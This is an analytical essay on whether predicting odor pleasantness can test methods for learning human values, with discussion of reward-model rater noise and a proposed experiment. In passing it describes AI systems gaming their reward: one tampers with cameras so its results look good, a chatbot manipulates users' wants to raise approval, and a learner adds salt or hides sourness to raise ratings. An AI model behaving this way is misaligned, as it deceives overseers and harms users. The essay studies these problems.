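The perfumer shares most of her biology with her customers, but a machine's tastes might have no connection with theirs. Suppose, in the invented example, that a machine's likings vary as widely as a person's but are unrelated to anyone's. If it assumed that people shared its likings, its typical error would be 40 points, compared with 28 for a person who made the same assumption. Even if it knew every panel mean exactly, moving each prediction halfway from that mean toward its own liking would raise its typical error from 20 points to 26.

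Training on people's ratings would correct much of this bias, because the machine's own likings would be poor predictors and it could learn to ignore them. The bias would be harder to catch with something nobody had rated yet, such as a new molecule, where the machine might fall back on its own reaction with no human rating to check it against.

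## What reports leave undecided about values

Even if a learner could predict every rating a customer would give, for any smell, under any label and at any hour of the day, it would still have to work out which ratings reflect what she wants and which are mistakes. It would need that distinction to act on her values, and collecting more ratings can't settle it.

### Goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, represents her goals by giving a number to each thing she could do in each situation. The planner, *p*, includes her skills, biases and slips, and turns those goals into behavior, *p*(*R*). An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer *R* from it.

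1. Any goals fit any behavior, because for every *R* there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior anyway.
2. Watching her for longer doesn't help. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.
3. Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
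4. Some absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be.
5. For every sensible pair, there is another of about the same simplicity with exactly the opposite goals.

In one absurd pair, a woman who rates smells cares about nothing and just produces her ratings. In another, her only goal is to give exactly those ratings, and she always achieves it. In a third, her only goal is to avoid giving them, and she always fails. In the pair with opposite goals, she loves the smells she rates low and always reports the reverse of her liking.

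Simplicity doesn't rule these out, as an example with invented program lengths shows. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all her ratings has 10,000 characters. Any pair that fits her ratings becomes such a program once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the goals. If that instruction takes 50 characters, no pair can be shorter than 9,950. The first absurd pair needs only the ratings program and a line stating that she has no goals, which together take about 10,050 characters. A sensible pair could therefore be at most about 100 characters shorter.

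The description of a sensible pair will probably be longer, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality, which observation can't supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Odor researchers make one when they assume that people who call a smell pleasant usually like it. They can safely use it to rule out the case of the woman who reports everything in reverse, but it doesn't settle harder cases.

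### Three explanations of one low rating

Isovaleric acid, which experimenters have presented both as cheese and as sweat, is a harder case. Suppose people rate it 45 with no label, 65 when it is labeled "cheddar cheese" and 25 when it is labeled "body odor". At least three explanations fit these invented numbers.

| Explanation | How much people like it | What the labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Biased report | 45 under any name | Change the number people give, but not their liking |
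| Real dislike | 25 under any name | "Body odor" gets an honest answer, and people overrate the smell otherwise |
| Liking depends on belief | 65 as cheese, 25 as sweat, 45 if unsure | Change the liking itself, so no rating is a mistake |

A learner could build any of these explanations into its model and predict all three ratings perfectly. But they have different implications for a company that adds the compound to a snack and prints "cheddar" on the bag. If liking depends on belief, the label makes customers enjoy the snack more. If belief only biases reports, the label raises only the company's survey scores. If people really dislike the smell, the label helps to sell them something unpleasant.

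Other behavior can help choose between these explanations, as when people drink more of a solution they also rate as more pleasant. But that is evidence of enjoyment only if people drink more of what they enjoy. This assumption is reasonable, but it is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say has to come from outside the data.

Sometimes a rater may have no liking to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings that AI developers collect to train chatbots. One person saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The team also compared the harm ratings that one person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater scored a request for help with sabotaging a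 nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. As with the cheese, the wording could have changed the rater's opinion or only the answer, but here the rater may also have failed to understand one of the prompts.

### Why perfect prediction isn't enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. He calls working out what the person wants from this table the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

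His reasoning starts from the hope that AI systems will make better decisions than people do. To improve on a person's decisions, a system has to depart from them in the right places, so it needs a model of the person's mistakes. Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of someone's behavior reproduces their mistakes too. A learner trained on a perfumer's choices could become as good as the perfumer this way, but to do better, it would have to know which of those choices were wrong.

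Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. Rating a smell seems to be such a task. A very simple model of error, which splits a rating into stable liking and random inconsistency, works tolerably well for odors in unmarked jars. If Christiano is right, we should expect to succeed at predicting liking for odors, so that success is no evidence against his argument.

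### Caring about things nobody can smell

A shopper who sniffs a carton of milk mainly wants milk that hasn't gone sour, and she uses the smell as evidence. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that most human values are like this. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they sense. They also want these things to be real, not just to appear so.

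Suppose the shopper values fresh milk at 10 and sour milk at −10. If a clean smell means a 90% chance that the milk is fresh, a clean-smelling carton is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to her. A second shopper cares only about the smell and values any clean-smelling carton at 8. As long as both can judge the milk only by its smell, they make the same choices, so a learner that sees only their purchases can't tell them apart. Now suppose the learner advises a dairy, which adds a scent that hides sourness. The second shopper is as well off as before. The first doesn't know about the scent, so she keeps buying and often gets sour milk.

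Neither shopper is irrational, and Wentworth shows that the problem arises even for a perfect reasoner, who must act on estimates of anything she can't observe. Someone may care whether the farmers who grew her coffee are happy but never find out. Her purchases then can't show how much their actual happiness matters to her.

A person's model of the world can also contain things that don't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A food company might ask the same about a customer who buys a tea to flush out toxins that aren't there. The company could give her the taste, the belief that the tea is working, or the health she hopes for, and her purchases don't show which of these would give her what she values.

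To solve the problem, a learner would have to find what in the world, if anything, each part of a person's model refers to. The principal odor map is a modest success of this kind. It places molecules that people call "floral" close together. Because the map's distances also track metabolism, the category may refer to a real pattern in how living things make odorants. Wentworth expects "tree" to refer to a real pattern too, because even an alien would find it useful to notice that trees resemble one another.

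Lee's team trained the network behind the map on people's words for smells. The general encoders that Huang and Sun tested had no such training and matched people's ratings poorly.

Even in the odor map, none of the 256 coordinates has to stand for anything on its own. A programmer could mix the coordinates, adjust the final layer to undo the mixing, and get the same predictions. Any correspondence with human categories lies in how the molecules are arranged on the map, so nobody can tell how floral a molecule smells just by looking up one coordinate.

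The map also covers only qualities that depend closely on the molecule. If a sour carton and a fresh one released the same molecules, they would get the same coordinates. The map shows that a learner can find what "floral" refers to, but not that it could do the same for "fresh" or "fairly traded".

### Four meanings of "she likes it"

A pleasantness rating can stand for at least four things, and odor research often treats them as one. They come apart easily at dinner.

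A guest tells her host that the soup is nine out of ten. Her report may not match her experience, because she might find the soup too salty but want to be polite.

Suppose instead that she enjoys the soup as much as she says, then learns that the stock contains pork, which she has decided not to eat. Although she enjoyed the soup, her considered preference is to leave it, meaning that this is what she would choose after learning the facts and thinking about them.

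What is good for a person may also differ from her report, her experience and her considered preference. If a woman with high blood pressure enjoys a soup, says so, and decides that the taste is worth it knowing how salty it is, the soup matches all three but may still harm her. Some philosophers would say that her considered preference settles what is good for her, but her doctor might disagree.

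When a volunteer smells a rose odorant in an unmarked jar, enjoyment, politeness, curiosity and health rarely conflict. She has no host to please and little to learn about the rose, and one sniff won't hurt her. Odor researchers can therefore reasonably treat the four as one value, but this stops being safe once someone uses the predictions to design food. For example, a learner that adjusts soup to raise its ratings may keep adding salt at the expense of people's health.

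If experts judge what is good for people instead, their judgments also need checking. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) evaluates chatbots' emotional support by more than user preference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among experts was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed, but only 0.40 on a quality called "endorse". Even perfect agreement that a reply was soothing wouldn't show that being soothed left the user better off.

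### How smell compares with reward models

The human judgments behind reward models have the same kinds of noise and disagreement as odor ratings, and several recent studies measure how much.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons after three days without seeing their first choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much" better (74%) than "slightly" better (59%).

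In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, but a language model matched the majority's choice 72% of the time.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to predict individuals' choices. They split each person's reward model into a shared part and a personal part. Their data covered 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each, from Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). An existing reward model predicted 64% of new choices correctly, and the shared part raised this to 67%. The personal parts added nothing measurable. The method can find strong personal tastes, since it recovered ones the team had planted in artificial data. Real ones may be weaker, or take a form the method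 can't represent.

Odor studies mostly report correlations, which we can roughly convert to the probability that two sets of ratings put a pair of odors in the same order. If ratings follow a bell curve and the two sets have correlation *r*, that probability is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. The retest correlation of 0.81 that Bierling and colleagues found becomes about 80%.

| How often the two favor the same side of a pair | Odor pleasantness | Text |
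|---|---|---|
| One person on two occasions | about 80%, Bierling and colleagues | 68%, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Two people | about 65%, Arshamian's nine cultures | 56%, *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| Learner and the group | 74%, Claude Opus 4.6 on molecules | 72%, *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| Learner and one person | about 63%, first DREAM contest | 67%, Eldagla and colleagues |

The two columns are surprisingly close, but they don't show that smell is easier or harder to judge. Some odors were chosen for their extreme ratings, which makes agreement easier, and Claude's pairs had clearly different ratings. The 68% comes from only ten people, so the true figure could easily be 60% or 75%.

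Choices have a noise ceiling too. If a person picks her usual side of every pair with probability *q*, her choices on two occasions match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This equals 0.68 when *q* is 0.8, so a perfect learner would predict 80% of her choices. But if she is certain about some pairs and guesses on the rest, a perfect learner would predict only 68%. The ceiling lies between the two. For clear preferences, the same reasoning gives a range of 74% to 85%. The memory study's model predicted 72.8% of those, so it may be close to the limit or well below it. Existing reward models averaged 58.8%.

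As in the odor studies, a model can look better than people because one person's ratings are an unreliable standard. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts correlated with one another at 0.158 on average, while a language model's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.715. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that average has a reliability of 0.75, so a perfect learner could reach a correlation of 0.87. The best score for average pleasantness in the first DREAM contest was similar, at 0.71, but a perfect learner could have scored higher there than in the expert study because more people had rated each odor.

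### Agreement made by filtering

Some published figures for chatbot ratings are much higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Three to five people scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores closest together and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart.

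Suppose five people answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. Filtering leaves 1, 2 and 2, which looks like near-consensus, although two of the five preferred the other answer. The 0.89 describes only the ratings that were kept, so it isn't evidence that people agree about chatbots. Filtering is still a sensible way to remove careless work, and the reward models trained on the data scored well on standard tests. Odor researchers filter too. Lee's team admitted only panelists with consistent ratings.

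Removing less consistent raters can also change the majority's verdict. When Ghafouri's team did this with one dataset, the verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent raters tended to see more harm. The team treats the inconsistent ratings as less trustworthy, but consistency doesn't show that the stricter raters were right, since a rater who marks everything 100 is perfectly consistent.

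A learner's accuracy likewise depends on which pairs remain in the test. The best reward model in Wang's study scored 82.4% on a benchmark covering chat, safety, math and code, where many answers are simply right or wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) controlled for grammar, factual errors and length in pairs of creative writing, and standard reward models scored only 52.7%, close to guessing.

Accuracy can also fall on new material. In *LitBench* (2025), the best reward model agreed with human preferences on 78% of story pairs, but people disagreed with its choices on newly generated stories about 40% of the time.

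A test of personal preferences can also reward general knowledge. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one answer that met a particular user's needs and one that deliberately ignored them. The best reward model picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best category, but the models received no information about the user in that test, so they can't have learned her tastes. Human judges gave the right answers somewhat higher marks for general helpfulness, which probably explains part of the score.

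### Where the comparison breaks down

Smell is an easier problem than values, partly because researchers can present an odor again and compare the answers, while nobody can choose a career twice from the same starting point. Repeating an odor has limits, since people adapt. In *Attentional modulation of contamination sensitivity*, ratings of cake, perfume and pine held steady over a task, while broth seemed to become less pleasant.

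Odor panelists also rarely gain anything by lying, but people who rate a chatbot's answers about taxes or abortion may want to change what it tells everyone else, which gives them a reason to misreport their views.

A molecular model doesn't influence the people whose responses it predicts. A chatbot can change what its users want by talking to them, so it could raise its predicted approval that way instead of by serving them better. Perfume companies can slowly change people's preferences through advertising and exposure, but the learner in a laboratory study can't.

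The largest difference between judging smells and judging AI work is that a person who sniffs a vial has all she needs to say whether she likes it, while people increasingly ask AI systems for work they can't fully check, such as a long program with a hidden flaw. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that searches for actions whose results look good on camera, some of which work by tampering with the cameras. Raters who saw only the footage could be honest and perfectly consistent and still approve of a disaster.

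Success with smell is weak evidence that the same method would work for values. Failure with smell is more informative, but only if the same cause would also arise with values. In some ways smell is harder. English speakers have few words for it, differences in receptor genes give people different signals from the same molecule, and tiny changes to a molecule can transform its odor. People write and argue about their values at length, which gives a learner much more evidence. A model that can't predict the smell of a new musk has failed at chemistry, which has no bearing on whether it could learn someone's views on honesty.

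### Is smell a good test?

Odor ratings are a good way to test methods of measuring preferences. To test a claim that a method can separate a person's stable preferences from her inconsistency after ten answers, researchers can have her rate ten odors, use the method to predict her ratings of others, and then have her rate those others often enough to learn what she really likes. If the method fails there, it is unlikely to work for moral questions that each person answers once. Researchers can avoid making the learner predict smell from chemical structure by giving it other people's ratings of the odors instead.

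Predicting a panel's ratings of smells and flavors is a poor way to test whether an AI system would act on people's values. A learner could get an excellent score by predicting the panel mean and still serve pork to a vegetarian. People can hardly be mistaken about whether they are enjoying a smell right now, so the test leaves out the mistakes that Christiano considers the main difficulty. It also leaves out hidden facts like those that mattered to the milk shopper.

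The objection seems decisive against broad claims, such as the claim that accurate odor prediction shows that value learning is feasible. It doesn't count against using smell to find faults in the simpler steps, and reward models evidently still have such faults.

### A better experiment

Researchers could fix some of these weaknesses by using drinks, which people consume repeatedly, and by making the four targets conflict on purpose.

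1. Two hundred people taste 40 drinks, each on two different days, with descriptions assigned at random. The repeats measure inconsistency, and the random descriptions measure the effect of words.
2. Half of the drinks have a property that nobody can taste. For every bottle, the researchers donate to a charity that the participant chose earlier. They reveal which drinks these are only at the end.
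3. A learner trains on the first-sip ratings. It then designs a new drink for each of 200 new people and writes the description, so it can raise the rating by improving either the drink or the words.
4. Each new participant takes home the learner's drink and the most popular of the original 40. After a month, the researchers tell her about the sugar, the donations and any false claims in the descriptions. She then chooses which drink to receive free for another month.
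5. A dietitian who hasn't seen the ratings assesses how each drink fits her diet.

Suppose the learner's drink beats the popular one by 12 points at the first sip, but by only 5 when served with a plain description. The wording would then account for 7 points of the lead. If only 40% of participants still choose the drink after a month, the learner has improved their reports without satisfying their considered preferences. A second learner, also given earlier participants' choices after a month, could show how much better data would narrow this gap between reports and considered preferences.

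The researchers could add a group of raters who earn a bonus if a drink containing ginger wins. That would show how much a few self-interested raters can distort the result and whether the learner can detect them.

The donations stand in for hidden flaws in work that people can't check. The researchers know the truth about the donations, so they can reveal it at the end of the month, which they couldn't do with a flaw nobody knew about. The experiment also assumes that an informed choice after a month is better evidence of what someone values than a rating at the first sip. Most people would probably accept that, but the tasting data alone could not establish it.
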